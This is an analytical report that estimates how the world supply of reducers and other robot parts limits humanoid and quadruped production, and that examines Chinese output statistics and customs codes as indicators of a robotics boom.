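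A world output of 2.4 to 5.3 million strain wave reducers is therefore more plausible, which would be enough for at most 200,000 to 440,000 humanoids, down from 1 million. Strain wave reducers would then be the scarcest part in the table.

The estimate of world planetary reducer output may be too low. 纽氏达特 (Newstart), which describes itself as the leading Chinese brand, plans a factory that would make 1.5 million precision planetary reducers and drive modules a year, half the estimated world output. GearKo, a smaller supplier, advertises a capacity of 1 million planetary and strain wave units a year, up from 400,000. This evidence is weak, because Newstart's factory is only planned and GearKo's figure comes from a marketing page. But TrendForce's *Promising Future for Humanoid Robots Spurs Growth in Reducer Industry* (2024) describes the planetary market as relatively fragmented, so an estimate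 can easily miss some manufacturers. If true output were 6 million a year, the supply of planetary reducers could support at most 1 million humanoids a year.

### How robot design changes the ceiling

Designers can shift demand from one type of reducer to another. *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (humanoid.guide, 2026) shows a typical humanoid with strain wave reducers in the arms, low-ratio gears in the legs, and hands moved by forearm motors that pull on tendons. A low-ratio gear reduces the motor's speed by a factor of only 5 to 10, compared with 50 to 160 for a strain wave reducer, so an outside force can still turn the joint backwards, which protects the leg when it hits the ground.

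According to the newsletter calypsoresearch, Tesla's Optimus has about 14 strain wave reducers and 14 planetary roller screws, which suit slow, precise lifting, while Unitree's G1 and H1 have low-ratio planetary gears at every joint, which suit running and jumping. But the newsletter's sales forecast assumes about five strain wave reducers in each G1, which is inconsistent with that description.

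Dexterous hands could affect how many robots the supply supports more than the choice of gear in the arms and legs. Denain and Rivière's reference robot has simple hands, but they report roughly 50 actuators in each hand of the current Optimus and warn that such designs could at least triple demand for reducers. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* counts 50 across both hands, plus 28 in the body.

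The effect on the ceiling depends on which reducers the design uses:

| Design | Reducers that set the limit | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reference humanoid | 6 planetary, out of 3 million | 500,000 |
| 14 strain wave reducers, as in Optimus | 14 strain wave, out of 12 million | 860,000 |
| The same design, with the lower supply estimate | 14 strain wave, out of 2.41 million | 170,000 |
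| Planetary reducers at all 22 joints | 22 planetary, out of 3 million | 136,000 |
| Reference humanoid with 50 planetary gears in its hands | 56 planetary, out of 3 million | 54,000 |

The last row is only a rough guide. Finger gears are far smaller than the reducers in a hip or shoulder, so a factory can't simply switch from one to the other. The world's supply of finger gears may therefore be larger or smaller than the table assumes. Denain and Rivière doubt that hands will limit the first large wave of robots. Warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers.

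Some companies are preparing to use other types of gear if strain wave reducers become scarce. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, by evidenceengineering, reports seven patent filings by Figure on cycloidal reducers and describes them as a hedge. But switching would make cycloidal reducers scarce instead. If they replaced the 12 strain wave units in the reference humanoid, each robot would need 16 cycloidal reducers, and the current supply of 2 million would be enough for 125,000 robots.

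### More supply by 2028 and 2030

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with suppliers' current expansion plans. Multiplying today's ceiling by two and four gives 1 million humanoids a year in 2028 and 2 million in 2030. Their own range for 2030 is 1.5 to 3 million. In a sudden demand boom, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They argue that reducers are much easier to make than computer chips because the factories work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and do not need clean rooms. Chinese makers also invest aggressively despite low margins.

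McKinsey is more cautious about strain wave reducers, which require dedicated tools, precise measuring equipment and lengthy approval by robot makers. calypsoresearch estimates that a new supplier needs about five years to qualify at industrial precision. In its base case, humanoids would need about three times the world's current strain wave capacity in 2028. But that forecast includes 200,000 Optimus robots, and Tesla has already missed much smaller targets.

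Humanoids and quadrupeds will also have to share the supply, so they cannot both reach their separate ceilings at once. Denain and Rivière project about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year by the end of 2027. With 6 planetary reducers in each humanoid and 4 in each quadruped, they would need 3.2 million reducers a year. That is slightly more than today's estimated world output, although neither type would have reached its ceiling.

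A shortage could also start further up the supply chain, with the rare-earth magnets that strong joint motors need. McKinsey reports that China has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for processing and refining them. Changes to Chinese export licensing have already disrupted supply, and Elon Musk has said that magnet shortages affected Optimus production. Dividing world output by parts per robot cannot reveal this kind of limit, because robot makers may be unable to get magnets that have been produced.

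### How much a robot boom would show

If other buyers do not change their purchases, a boom in humanoid production would raise output of each part in proportion to the share humanoids already use. In 2025, 16,000 humanoids with 6 planetary reducers each used 96,000 of the 3 million made, or 3.2 percent. Doubling humanoid production would therefore raise planetary reducer output by only 3.2 percent.

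Ordinary market swings are larger than that. According to Mou, precision gear revenue fell by more than 10 percent in 2024 and rose by 7.8 percent in 2025. A 3 percent rise in planetary reducer output would therefore be no reason to suspect that humanoid production had doubled.

Other robots use much more. The calculation below assumes that each arm has six servo motors, three RV reducers and three strain wave reducers. EVSINT describes this reducer layout for heavier models.

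| Part and assumed world output | Used by 16,000 humanoids | Used by 81,000 quadrupeds | Used by 570,000 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, 3 million | 3.2% | 10.8% | – |
| RV reducers, 2 million | 3.2% | – | 86% |
| Strain wave reducers, 12 million | 1.6% | 5.4% | 14% |
| Strain wave reducers, 2.41 million | 8% | 27% | 71% |
| Servo motors, 100 million | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.4% |

The shares for arms are upper estimates because many lighter arms have two RV reducers or none, and some have fewer than six joints. Mou's revenue figure works out to about $1,540 per arm, while three RV and three strain wave reducers would cost at least $2,550 at EVSINT's lowest prices. If the average arm had only 60 percent of the assumed reducers, arms would still use about half of all RV output. Doubling arm production would then raise RV output by about 50 percent, an increase that would be easy to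 notice.

In the row for 2.41 million strain wave reducers, robots alone account for 106 percent of world output, before any sales to chip equipment, medical devices or cars. So either world output is higher than that estimate or robots contain fewer strain wave reducers than the calculation assumes, and both are likely. Unitree makes about 40 percent of the world's quadrupeds, and if its robot dogs have the same planetary gears as its humanoids, they certainly contain fewer strain wave reducers than assumed.

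If current trends continue, quadruped production will grow 2.3-fold in a year and humanoid production fourfold. Quadrupeds would then add about 14 percent to demand for planetary reducers, and humanoids about 10 percent. A surge in planetary reducer output today could therefore come mainly from quadrupeds, and an observer would need quadruped production figures to tell which type of robot was driving it.

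The signal from humanoids is strengthening quickly. Shipments of roughly 19,000 to 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 correspond to about 40,000 a year, which would use 8 percent of current planetary output instead of 3 percent. Denain and Rivière's projections imply that humanoids and quadrupeds would use more than half of planetary output by the end of 2027, even if that output had doubled by then.

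A single component maker's sales can reveal more about humanoid production than the world total if many of its customers build humanoids. calypsoresearch attributes 30 percent of Leaderdrive's revenue in early 2025 to humanoids. Harmonic Drive Systems expected 2.5 billion yen of humanoid orders in the year to March 2026, according to *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025). That would equal only about 4 percent of the 57 billion yen in sales forecast for the same year in Quartr's *Harmonic Drive Systems (6324) Q2 2026 earnings summary*.

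### Which parts deserve tracking

For a single type of robot, the same percentage shows how close production is to a shortage of a part and how much of that part's supply the robots use. Production of 16,000 humanoids, for example, is 3.2 percent of the planetary ceiling and uses 3.2 percent of the planetary supply. The two measures differ when all robots are counted, because arms use large amounts of some parts that most humanoids don't need. The supply of some parts can also grow faster than that of others, and a part made for cars or factory machines may not fit a robot.

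This ranking combines the ceilings with McKinsey's assessment of supply risks. The shares are rough, especially for controllers and sensors.

| Part | Rank by closeness to binding | Rank by share of sales going to robots | Estimated robot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducers | 1 | 2 | About 14% of planetary, at least 20% of strain wave, half or more of RV |
| Actuators | 2 | 1 | Most complete joint units |
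| Roller screws | 3 | 6 | About 1%, all for humanoids |
| Torque sensors and encoders | 4 | 4 | At least 5% |
| Controllers | 5 | 3 | About 9%, if each arm needs one |
| Servo motors | 6 | 5 | About 5% |

Strain wave reducers are the best single part to track because they rank near the top on both measures. But arms, quadrupeds and humanoids all use them, so an analyst has to subtract the demand from arms before drawing conclusions about humanoids. RV reducers are the clearest signal for heavy arms but a poor one for humanoids. Planetary reducers are a weak signal now but could become a strong one within two years.

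Complete actuators go mostly to robots, but sales figures miss much of their production. McKinsey says most humanoid makers develop their own actuators because no supplier offers a standard one. Live in the Future's *Nobody Announced Enough Actuators* claims that known world capacity is under 2 million precision actuators a year, while makers' announced targets would require more than 7 million by 2028. Such targets deserve strong skepticism. According to CSET, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced a million factory robots by 2014 but had installed only 40,000 by 2016.

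McKinsey considers the shortage risk for roller screws even more acute than for strain wave reducers, because few companies make them, deliveries take long and designers have few substitutes. But Denain and Rivière's ceiling for roller screws is three times the one for planetary reducers. A design such as Optimus, with 14 screws, could make that ceiling much lower. Humanoids accounted for only about 1 percent of the roller screw supply in 2025, so doubling humanoid production would hardly have changed total sales. Prices and delivery times for the high-precision screws that robots need would probably change sooner.

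Torque sensors and encoders have the same ceiling, but McKinsey rates six-axis force and torque sensors as high risk and encoders as medium risk. A few robotics-focused firms make the six-axis sensors and must calibrate them carefully, with little automation. Encoders already exist in large numbers for other machines. Sales of six-axis sensors should therefore be a better signal of robot production than encoder sales, though many robots work without six-axis sensors.

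Servo motors and controllers are the least useful on their own. Carmakers and other industries already support motor production on a huge scale, and McKinsey attributes the difficulty with humanoid controllers to combining and certifying the electronics rather than to a shortage of parts. Their abundance is also an advantage, because motor sales to robot builders could keep rising for a while after a shortage has capped reducer output. An analyst would need separate figures for those sales, because only about one servo motor in twenty goes into a robot.

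## Chinese production statistics on reducers and robots

In May 2026 China's National Bureau of Statistics reported that output of robot reducers rose by 73.3 percent over the first four months of the year, while output of industrial robots rose by 25.7 percent. The figures appear in *1—4月份国民经济保持稳中有进发展态势* (王, 2026), an article in the bureau's own newspaper.

Chinese reducer output grew 73.3 percent from early 2025 while industrial robot output grew 25.7 percent, so factories made about 38 percent more reducers per robot (1.733 / 1.257 = 1.38). Robot makers may have been buying parts for a surge in output that had not yet begun. But the extra reducers might also have been used in other machines, stockpiled or exported, and the statistics bureau's methods affect both growth rates.

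### What the bureau counts

The National Bureau of Statistics of China's monthly survey covers all industrial companies with annual main business revenue of at least 20 million yuan, about $3 million, according to the notes to its *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026* (2026). At an average price of $224 per strain wave reducer, a specialist maker could sell about 13,000 a year without reaching that threshold. Companies do not have to report in January, so the year's first figures combine January and February and come out in March.

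The survey covers 626 products, but the standard monthly table shows only a few dozen. Industrial robots have their own row, and the bureau added one for service robots in March 2025 (Feng, 2025, *China debuts economic data on service robots as humanoid industry grows*). The new row is of little use for tracking humanoids. Chinese companies made 10.3 million service robots in the first half of 2026, most of which must be cheap machines such as robot vacuum cleaners, and some 20,000 humanoids would be only 0.2 percent of that total. The table also does not show whether the bureau counts humanoids as service robots, as industrial robots or not at all.

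The table has no row for reducers. Their growth rates became public because the bureau's spokesman, Fu Linghui, mentioned them at a press briefing while describing the growth of new industries. Officials tend to pick strong figures for this purpose, so the public is more likely to hear about reducer output when it is growing fast.

### Reducer and robot growth in 2026

Fu also said that reducer output rose by 38.3 percent and robot output by 15.1 percent in April alone, according to the briefing transcript in 中国信息报 (2026). A separate transcript, 中国电子报's *1—4月份我国规上工业增加值同比增长5.6%，继续保持较快增长* (2026), has the same numbers, so a printing error is unlikely.

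The table below compares these figures with growth in industrial robot output. The robot figures up to June come from the bureau's monthly releases. Those for later periods come from three reports on its briefings: Global Times' *China's industrial output growth picks up in August as high-tech, robot output* (2026), 新华网's *前三季度我国工业机器人产量同比增长29.1%* (2026) and 王's *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Growth of robot reducer output | Growth of industrial robot output |
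|---|---|---|
| January–February | – | 31.1% |
| March | – | 24.4% |
| April | 38.3% | 15.1% |
| June | – | 28.1% |
| August | – | 34.6% |
| October | – | 26% |
| January–March | – | 33.2% |
| January–April | 73.3% | 25.7% |
| January–June | – | 28.0% |
| January–September | – | 29.1% |
| January–October | – | 32.3% |

The three later reports mention 3D printers and lithium-ion batteries alongside robots, but not reducers. Reducer growth may have slowed by then, or the officials may have chosen other examples.

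The two reducer figures imply that output grew by about 85 to 91 percent in the first quarter of 2026, if April accounted for between a quarter and a third of reducer output in early 2025. April's 38.3 percent growth was therefore a sharp slowdown. Robot growth also fell by more than half, from 33.2 percent in the first quarter to 15.1 percent in April. The gap between reducer and robot growth narrowed too, and factories made only 20 percent more reducers per robot in April than a year earlier.

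### Why last year's output keeps changing

Dividing this year's robot output by the figure published last year gives a misleading growth rate. In May 2025 the reported output for January to April was just over 221,000 robots, according to KrASIA's *China's robot output jumps 51.5% in April* (2025). A year later, the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in April 2026* (2026) put output for the same months at 323,009. The official growth rate is 25.7 percent, but these two figures imply 46 percent.

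The difference arises because the companies above the revenue threshold change every year. Before calculating growth, the bureau adjusts the earlier year's output so that both years cover the same companies as far as possible. If a robot maker passes the threshold in 2026, for example, the bureau can add its 2025 output to the 2025 total. The adjusted total for January to April 2025 is about 257,000 robots, which is the 2026 output divided by the official growth factor (323,009 ÷ 1.257).

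| Period | Output as first published | Base implied a year later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 71,547 | 81,000 | 13% |
| January–April 2025 | 221,000 | 257,000 | 16% |
| January–June 2025 | About 370,000 | 420,000 | 14% |
| All of 2024 | 556,000 | 604,000 | 9% |

The 370,000 for the first half of 2025 is an estimate, the midpoint between the four-month and eight-month totals. The eight-month total of about 519,000 is the January to September output of 595,000 (Yang, 2025, *China's industrial robot production overtakes 2024 levels amid automation drive*) minus September's 76,300 (TechNode, 2025, *China produces 76,300 industrial robots in September, up 28.3% y-o-y*). The last row assumes that MERICS's annual output figure of 556,000 refers to 2024.

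These adjustments can reverse a reported comparison. Yang reported that output in the first nine months of 2025 had already exceeded the total for all of 2024. The nine-month output of 595,000 did exceed the 2024 total as first published, but it is less than the adjusted total of 604,000.

The bureau also revises figures within the year. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation from January to February 2026* (2026) reported that robot output grew by 31.1 percent in those two months. *Industrial Production Operation in March 2026* (2026) reported growth of 24.4 percent for March but 33.2 percent for the whole quarter. A quarter cannot grow faster than both of its parts unless the underlying figures have changed. The quarterly total was about 2,000 robots higher than the sum of the two published outputs, and the 2025 base implied by the growth rates was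 about 5,000 lower.

A month later the total moved in the opposite direction. The bureau published 323,009 robots for the first four months, but the first-quarter figure plus April's output comes to 330,800. Subtracting the first-quarter total from the four-month total gives 85,455 robots for April and growth of about 9 percent, instead of the published 93,246 and 15.1 percent. Monthly growth rates therefore have to come from the monthly column.

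The briefing gave only growth rates for reducers, not output levels, so nobody outside the bureau can similarly check how much it adjusted the reducer base.

### Totals that seem to conflict

Two totals circulate for China's industrial robot output in 2025, 773,000 and 699,000. The higher one is the official figure from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's annual communiqué of 28 February 2026, which also reports growth of 28.0 percent. The China Machinery Industry Federation, a trade body, also reported 28 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's machinery industry records stable growth in 2025* (2026).

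If 699,000 were the full-year total, China would have produced only 104,000 robots in the last three months, or fewer than 35,000 a month, compared with 76,300 in September. The figure may cover only eleven months, since that would leave a plausible 74,000 for December.

The growth rates for autumn 2026 are harder to reconcile, though one of the contradictions is a press error. ПРАЙМ's *Производство промышленных роботов в Китае выросло на 26%* (2026) gives 26 percent as the growth in industrial robot output for January to October, but the Chinese account of the same briefing gives it for October alone. The figures for 3D printers confirm the mistake. ПРАЙМ gives 85.9 percent for the ten months, while the Chinese account gives that figure for October and 64.6 percent for the ten months, which is close to the 62.5 percent that 新华网 reported for the first nine months.

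Even after that error is corrected, the robot growth rates are inconsistent. Growth of 29.1 percent for the first nine months and 26 percent for October should give about 28.8 percent for the ten months, but the ten-month figure is 32.3 percent. Raising the 2026 total or lowering the 2025 base by about 3 percent would explain the difference, and the revisions in the March release had a slightly larger effect. A similar revision is therefore the most likely explanation, but confirming it would require the output levels for both periods. Either way, the rise from 29.1 to 32.3 percent is not evidence that robot production accelerated in October, because growth that month was below the nine-month average.

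### Did robot output catch up with reducers?

If the extra reducers were meant for industrial robots, robot output should have surged a few months later. Output growth recovered from 15.1 percent in April to 28.1 percent in June and 34.6 percent in August, but it never came near 73 percent.

Much of that recovery also reflects what happened a year earlier. April 2025 was an exceptional month, with growth of 51.5 percent, which made April 2026 look weak. Combining the growth rates of both years removes this distortion:

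| Period | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 51.5% | 15.1% | 74% |
| January–April | 34.1% | 25.7% | 69% |
| January–September | 29.8% | 29.1% | 68% |

By this measure, robot output grew at almost the same pace throughout, doubling about every two years and eight months. The May reducer figure was not followed by faster growth in industrial robot production, at least until October. Reducer output may still lead robot output by a longer interval, but robot makers would then have to hold the reducers for more than six months.

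A single pair of months provides very weak evidence that reducer production leads robot production by four months: reducer growth was 38.3 percent in April, and robot growth was close to that in August, at 34.6 percent. Reducer and robot growth also both slowed in April, which counts against a lead.

The bureau also announced the reducer and robot figures at the same briefing, so the reducer data were not available any earlier. They could still give early notice of humanoid production, because humanoid shipment counts for the first half of 2026 did not appear until August, three months after the reducer figure. However, the reducer figure did not show which robots the reducers were for.

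### Where the extra reducers may have gone

Humanoids and quadrupeds could account for a large part of the gap. Based on the shipment counts, manufacturers shipped about 10,000 more humanoids in January to April 2026 than a year earlier, if the increase was spread evenly over the first half. At 22 reducers each, these would need 220,000 reducers. If quadruped production followed the trend estimated by Denain and Rivière, it rose from about 20,000 to 46,000 between the same two periods. The additional 26,000 quadrupeds, at 12 reducers each, would need another 312,000, for a total of about 530,000.

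How much of the gap humanoids and quadrupeds explain depends on how many reducers China makes, which the bureau has not published. Suppose China made 1 million robot reducers in January to April 2025, or about 3 million a year. Growth of 73.3 percent would mean 733,000 more, compared with 257,000 if reducers had grown only as fast as industrial robots, so the gap would be 476,000. Demand for reducers from humanoids and quadrupeds would have risen by about 80,000 if it had grown at the pace of industrial robots. Its faster growth added another 450,000, which is almost the whole gap. If China made 2 million reducers in those four months, that 450,000 would be about half the gap.

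These are upper estimates, because they use world production of both types of robot and assume that the bureau counts all the reducers. The bureau may not count gears that humanoid makers produce for their own actuators, and small robot dogs may use simple gears that it does not class as robot reducers.

Trade data support rapid growth in humanoids, though from a small base. China's humanoid exports rose by 210 percent in the first quarter, according to 24 часа's *От януари до май приходите на компаниите за роботика надхвърлиха 90 милиарда* (2026).

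**Stockbuilding** could explain the size of the gap just as well. If companies stored all the reducers beyond what growth in industrial robots would account for, they would have added about a month and a half of supply over the four months. Humanoid makers had reason to buy ahead of production, given forecasts that China could produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, such as the one in OFweek's industry report *机器人产业引擎、赋能与未来发展蓝皮书* (2026). Building a third of that number would take more than 700,000 reducers, over three times the amount implied by the increase in actual shipments.

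Stockbuilding also fits the slowdown in April, because it raises orders only briefly. But without official data on reducer stocks, it is impossible to distinguish stockbuilding from a real but uneven rise in demand. Later reducer figures would help, because if robot makers had only filled their warehouses, reducer growth should have dropped to or below the pace of robot growth by the summer.

A low base could also explain the 73.3 percent rise in reducer output. Robot makers were still using up surplus parts in 2024, and some may have continued to do so in early 2025. If reducer output fell by just 3 percent in January to April 2025, while robot output rose by 34.1 percent, then reducers and robots grew equally over the two years and the 73.3 percent rise was entirely a recovery. If reducer output instead rose by 15 percent in early 2025, factories still made 18 percent more reducers per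 robot than two years before. The bureau's reducer growth rate for early 2025 would show whether the rise was a recovery, so it would be more informative than another rate for 2026.

New companies in the survey are a less likely cause, because the bureau's method is meant to remove their effect. Even if the bureau had not adjusted the reducer base, and that base needed the same 16 percent increase as the robot base, reducer growth would still have been 49 percent, and factories would have made about 19 percent more reducers per robot, half the apparent increase. The figures would still include growth from companies that have just started making reducers, but that is a real increase in production.

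It is also unlikely that factory robots suddenly needed many more reducers each. The average would have had to rise in a single year from, for instance, 4 to 5.5. A shift towards heavier arms could raise it somewhat, and the International Federation of Robotics' figures show such a shift in 2025. According to Cumhuriyet's *Geçen yıl 354 bin sanayi robotunun kurulumu yapıldı* (2026), installations in China rose by 38 percent in the car industry and 44 percent in metal and machinery, compared with 20 percent overall. These two sectors' share of installations therefore grew from about 38 to 45 percent. If their robots had six reducers each and all others had three, the average would have risen by only 5 percent.

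The bureau's robot category may even have shifted toward machines with fewer precision reducers. Its output figure for 2025 grew by 28 percent, faster than the federation's count of installations in China, and the machines that only the bureau counts probably include simple ones that use fewer reducers.

Chinese reducers may also be replacing imported ones, in which case domestic reducer output could grow without any increase in robot production. To explain the whole gap, the domestic share of reducers in Chinese-built robots would have had to rise in one year from, for example, 50 to 69 percent or 60 to 83 percent. If the share was already above 73 percent, even a complete end to imports would not have been enough. Replacement probably explains part of the gap, because 24 часа reports that China's capacity for key robot parts has expanded considerably, but such a rapid rise in the domestic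 share would be surprising.

Robot brands show no such shift. The federation's figures, as reported by Cumhuriyet, imply that Chinese brands' share of installations in China fell from about 57 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2025. This is only indirect evidence, since a foreign company's Chinese factory may also buy Chinese reducers.

Exports can help explain the gap only if reducers leave China as separate parts, because a finished robot counts towards Chinese output wherever it is sold. If a fifth of China's reducers went abroad in early 2025 and domestic sales then grew at the pace of robot output, reducer exports would have had to reach 3.6 times their earlier level, or six times that level if the share was a tenth. Exports of finished industrial robots grew far more slowly, by 45.9 percent in value in the first quarter, according to the University of International Business and Economics'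 *中国工业机器人贸易月度监测报告* (2026). Customs records on parts can show whether reducer exports behaved differently.

The most plausible main causes therefore seem to be stockbuilding and demand from legged robots, though a low base is a serious alternative. These explanations have very different implications for an industrial explosion. Demand from legged robots would make the reducer figure a sign of a new industry growing from a small start, whereas stockbuilding or a low base would make it a temporary swing.

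### Output and sales of finished robots

Robot output can rise without factories buying more robots, because some of the output may remain unsold. Huanqiu's *税收数据视角下的2025年制造业发展亮点* (2026) reports that industrial robot makers' sales revenue, measured from tax invoices, grew by 17.4 percent in 2025. Official output grew by 28 percent. If both figures cover the same companies, revenue per robot made fell by about 8 percent. Lower prices, a shift towards cheaper robots or growing stocks of unsold ones could each explain the fall.

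The difference was smaller in early 2026. Robotics companies above the survey threshold had revenue of more than 90 billion yuan from January to May, 26.9 percent more than a year earlier, according to 24 часа. Robot output grew at a similar rate, so there is little sign that unsold robots were accumulating. However, the revenue figure covers the whole robotics industry, so rising sales of humanoids could be masking falling sales of factory arms.

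### Servo motors, controllers and sensors

The bureau's monthly tables contain no output figures for servo motors, robot controllers or robot sensors, and the May briefing did not mention these parts. The bureau may still collect figures for some of them among its 626 products. The China Machinery Industry Federation monitors 122 categories of machinery, and Xinhua's report on them also gives a growth rate for robots but not for these parts.

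The closest official figures cover much broader categories. In April 2026, value added rose 16.4 percent in electronic components and equipment manufacturing and 14.3 percent in smart device manufacturing. Phones, computers and data centres drive much of the demand for electronics. Output of integrated circuits grew 23.1 percent in the first half of 2026, but robot controllers use too few of them to affect the total. Electrical machinery, which includes most motor makers, grew only 3.1 percent in April, but that figure doesn't show whether output of the small share of motors used in robots rose or fell.

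This gap in the statistics rules out the most useful check on the reducer figure, a comparison with output of servo motors for robots. If servo motor output had also grown by about 70 percent in early 2026, a low base or a switch to domestic reducers would be a much less likely explanation. Growth of about 25 percent would suggest that the cause was specific to the reducer market. The evidence has to come from customs records and the accounts of companies that make the parts.

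## Customs data on robot parts

Importers and exporters have to declare each shipment's contents, value, and origin or destination. Customs offices therefore hold figures on motors, controllers and sensors, which China's monthly production tables leave out. China publishes detailed trade figures about three weeks after each month ends, at roughly the same time as its robot output, so publication delay would barely shorten any lead that parts shipments have over robot production. However, governments drew up the trade categories mainly to charge duty, and most robot parts share a category with products unrelated to robots.

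### How customs codes work

Nearly all countries classify goods with the same six-digit codes, which come from the Harmonized System, a list maintained by the World Customs Organization. Chapter 84 covers machinery, heading 8483 covers shafts, gears and bearing housings, and subheading 8483.40 covers gearboxes together with ball and roller screws.

Each country then adds its own digits. China's tariff lines have eight digits, and two more make finer distinctions, as in the entry on cash dispensers in the code database HSCIQ. The customs administration (海关总署) creates some of these ten-digit codes when a tax rule applies to only part of a tariff line, as it did for 2026 in *关于执行 2026 年关税调整方案及有关事宜的公告* (2025).

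The digits that countries add to the six-digit customs code can be very useful to an analyst or no use at all. China has separate lines under 8483.40 for roller screws (8483.4010) and planetary reducers (8483.4020), but it puts strain wave and RV reducers in a residual line (8483.4090). Japan has only two import lines under 8483.40, according to the tariff site Treayo. One covers marine reduction gears and continuously variable speed changers, and the other, called "Other", includes every robot reducer entering Japan. Japan also numbers its exports differently from its imports, according to the tariff listings at kanzei.or.jp, so Japanese exports to China can be matched with Chinese imports from Japan only at the six-digit level.

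### Where each robot part ends up

The table gives the usual code for each part. Borderline products can go elsewhere, especially sensors.

| Part | Usual code | What else the code contains |
|---|---|---|
| Strain wave, RV and planetary reducers | 8483.40 | Gearboxes for conveyors, ships, paper machines and wind turbines; torque converters |
| Roller screws and ball screws | 8483.40 | All of the above, and screws for machine tools |
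| Loose gears and reducer parts | 8483.90 | Toothed wheels and chain sprockets for any machine |
| Servo motors | 8501 | Motors for appliances, pumps and vehicles; generators |
| Robot controllers | 8537.10 | Control panels and cabinets for factories, buildings and ships |
| Permanent magnets | 8505.11 | Metal magnets for cars, wind turbines and loudspeakers |
| Encoders, force and torque sensors | Mostly 9031 | Measuring and testing instruments of many kinds |

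Even at the finest level of detail, American import figures can't separate gears used in robots from some gears used in other machines, because U.S. Customs and Border Protection gives them the same ten-digit code, 8483.40.5010. The ruling *The tariff classification and country of origin of a harmonic planetary reducer* (2026) assigns it to a reducer for joint actuators in robots, chip-making equipment and machine tools. *The tariff classification of gear reducer from China* (2025) assigns it to a reducer for a conveyor that packages and seals food. Strain wave gears from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have had the code since *The tariff classification of a series of harmonic drivegears* (1990).

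A customs code can come close to defining a single robot part, the RV reducer. Treayo's *英国 HS 8483402950 进口关税是多少* lists a British ten-digit code for cycloidal gear sets "of a kind used in robot arms", with a rated torque of 50 to 9,000 newton metres, a ratio between 1:50 and 1:475, and no more than one arc minute (a sixtieth of a degree) of lost motion. But Britain builds few robots, and its published trade figures normally stop at eight digits. The same code in Chinese or Japanese statistics would be one of the best available signals for heavy factory arms.

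Motors are even harder to track, because heading 8501 divides them by type of current and by power and has no category for servo motors. A motor usually keeps its code when the maker attaches a gearbox, so a complete actuator can count as a motor even though it contains a reducer. If suppliers switched from loose reducers to finished joints, gear exports would fall and motor exports would rise, with no change in the number of robots.

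Robot controllers share a customs heading with much larger equipment. A Chinese government list of parts eligible for import tax relief, *重大技术装备和产品进口关键零部件、原材料商品目录* (2025), gives 8537.1019 as one of the codes for the power units of cruise ships at least 200 metres long. Equipment for a single ship could account for more of one month's figures than a large order of robot controllers.

### How much a robot boom would move the gear code

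World trade under code 8483.40 was worth $21.2 billion in 2023, according to OEC's *848340 (Harmonized System 1992 for 6-digit)*. Germany exported the most, at $3.65 billion, followed by China at $3.18 billion. By Mou's figures, the whole precision gear market was worth about $3.2 billion in 2025, of which robots accounted for about $1.1 billion. Even if all those robot gears had been exported, they would have equaled only about 5 percent of the 2023 trade under the code, and humanoid gears, at roughly $80 million, 0.4 percent.

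Higher exports are one possible explanation for the surge in Chinese reducer output in early 2026. If China made 1 million robot reducers in January to April 2025 and exported a fifth of them, exports would have had to rise from 200,000 to 720,000 a year later to explain the whole gap between growth in reducer output and growth in robot output. At $224 each, the additional 520,000 reducers would be worth $116 million. At the 2023 rate, China exports about $1.1 billion of goods under customs code 8483.40 every four months, so the extra reducers would have raised that total by 11 percent, or by 5 to 6 percent if they cost half as much.

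An increase of that size might be visible, but more gearboxes for wind turbines or conveyors could produce it just as easily. Flat exports under the gear code could therefore help to rule out an export explanation, but an increase could not confirm one.

Unit values, meaning the value of a shipment divided by its weight or number of pieces, can recover some of the missing detail. Suppose one country ships 1,000 tonnes of heavy gearboxes at $15 per kilogram and 10 tonnes of robot reducers at $224 per kilogram. The average is about $17 per kilogram. If reducer shipments double, weight rises by only 1 percent, but value rises by 13 percent and the average price by 12 percent. These prices are illustrative, but the method works whenever robot parts cost far more per kilogram than the other goods in the code. It works best for one pair of countries at a time, because a shift in trade from a cheap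 supplier to an expensive one would also raise the average.

Price differences also distort trade balances. According to Bearing News' *Chinese Import and Export of Rolling Bearings in 2024*, the bearings China imported cost about four times as much by weight as those it exported. If reducers had the same price ratio, with imports at $400 each and exports at $100, $100 million of trade in each direction would look balanced even though China was exporting a million reducers and importing 250,000. Estimates of apparent consumption (domestic output plus imports minus exports) therefore have to use quantities. For reducers, they also require the level of Chinese output, which is unpublished.

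### Finished robots have codes of their own

The Harmonized System identifies finished robots much more clearly than their parts. Subheading 8479.50 covers industrial robots, and the 2022 edition added 8428.70 for industrial robots that lift and handle goods. China divides these subheadings further and has tariff lines elsewhere for welding robots, painting robots and the handling robots used in chip factories.

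The University of International Business and Economics in Beijing adds up nine of these lines in its monthly reports. The totals below, in millions of dollars, come from the reports for 2023, November 2024, November 2025 and March 2026.

| Period | Exports | Imports | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 791.1 | 2,045.3 | −1,254.2 |
| January–November 2024 | 992.8 | 1,128.1 | −135.3 |
| January–November 2025 | 1,500.4 | 1,252.8 | +247.6 |
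| January–March 2026 | 451.7 | 353.5 | +98.2 |

China went from large net imports of industrial robots to net exports in two years. The size of the surplus depends on the codes included. For the nine industrial codes, it was almost $250 million in eleven months. An export guide on the Ministry of Commerce's website, *出口商品技术指南——机器人* (2026), gives a surplus of only about $60 million for all of 2025 because it also counts surgical robots, of which China still imports far more than it exports.

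Household machines change the total even more. According to ICT Business' *China Robot Exports Rise to $1.7 Billion*, the government put robot exports in the first quarter of 2026 at 11.3 billion yuan, including 7.6 billion for cleaning robots and 3.2 billion for industrial robots. At seven yuan to the dollar, the industrial part is about $457 million, close to the university's $451.7 million. Reports of booming Chinese robot exports may therefore mostly reflect sales of cleaning robots.

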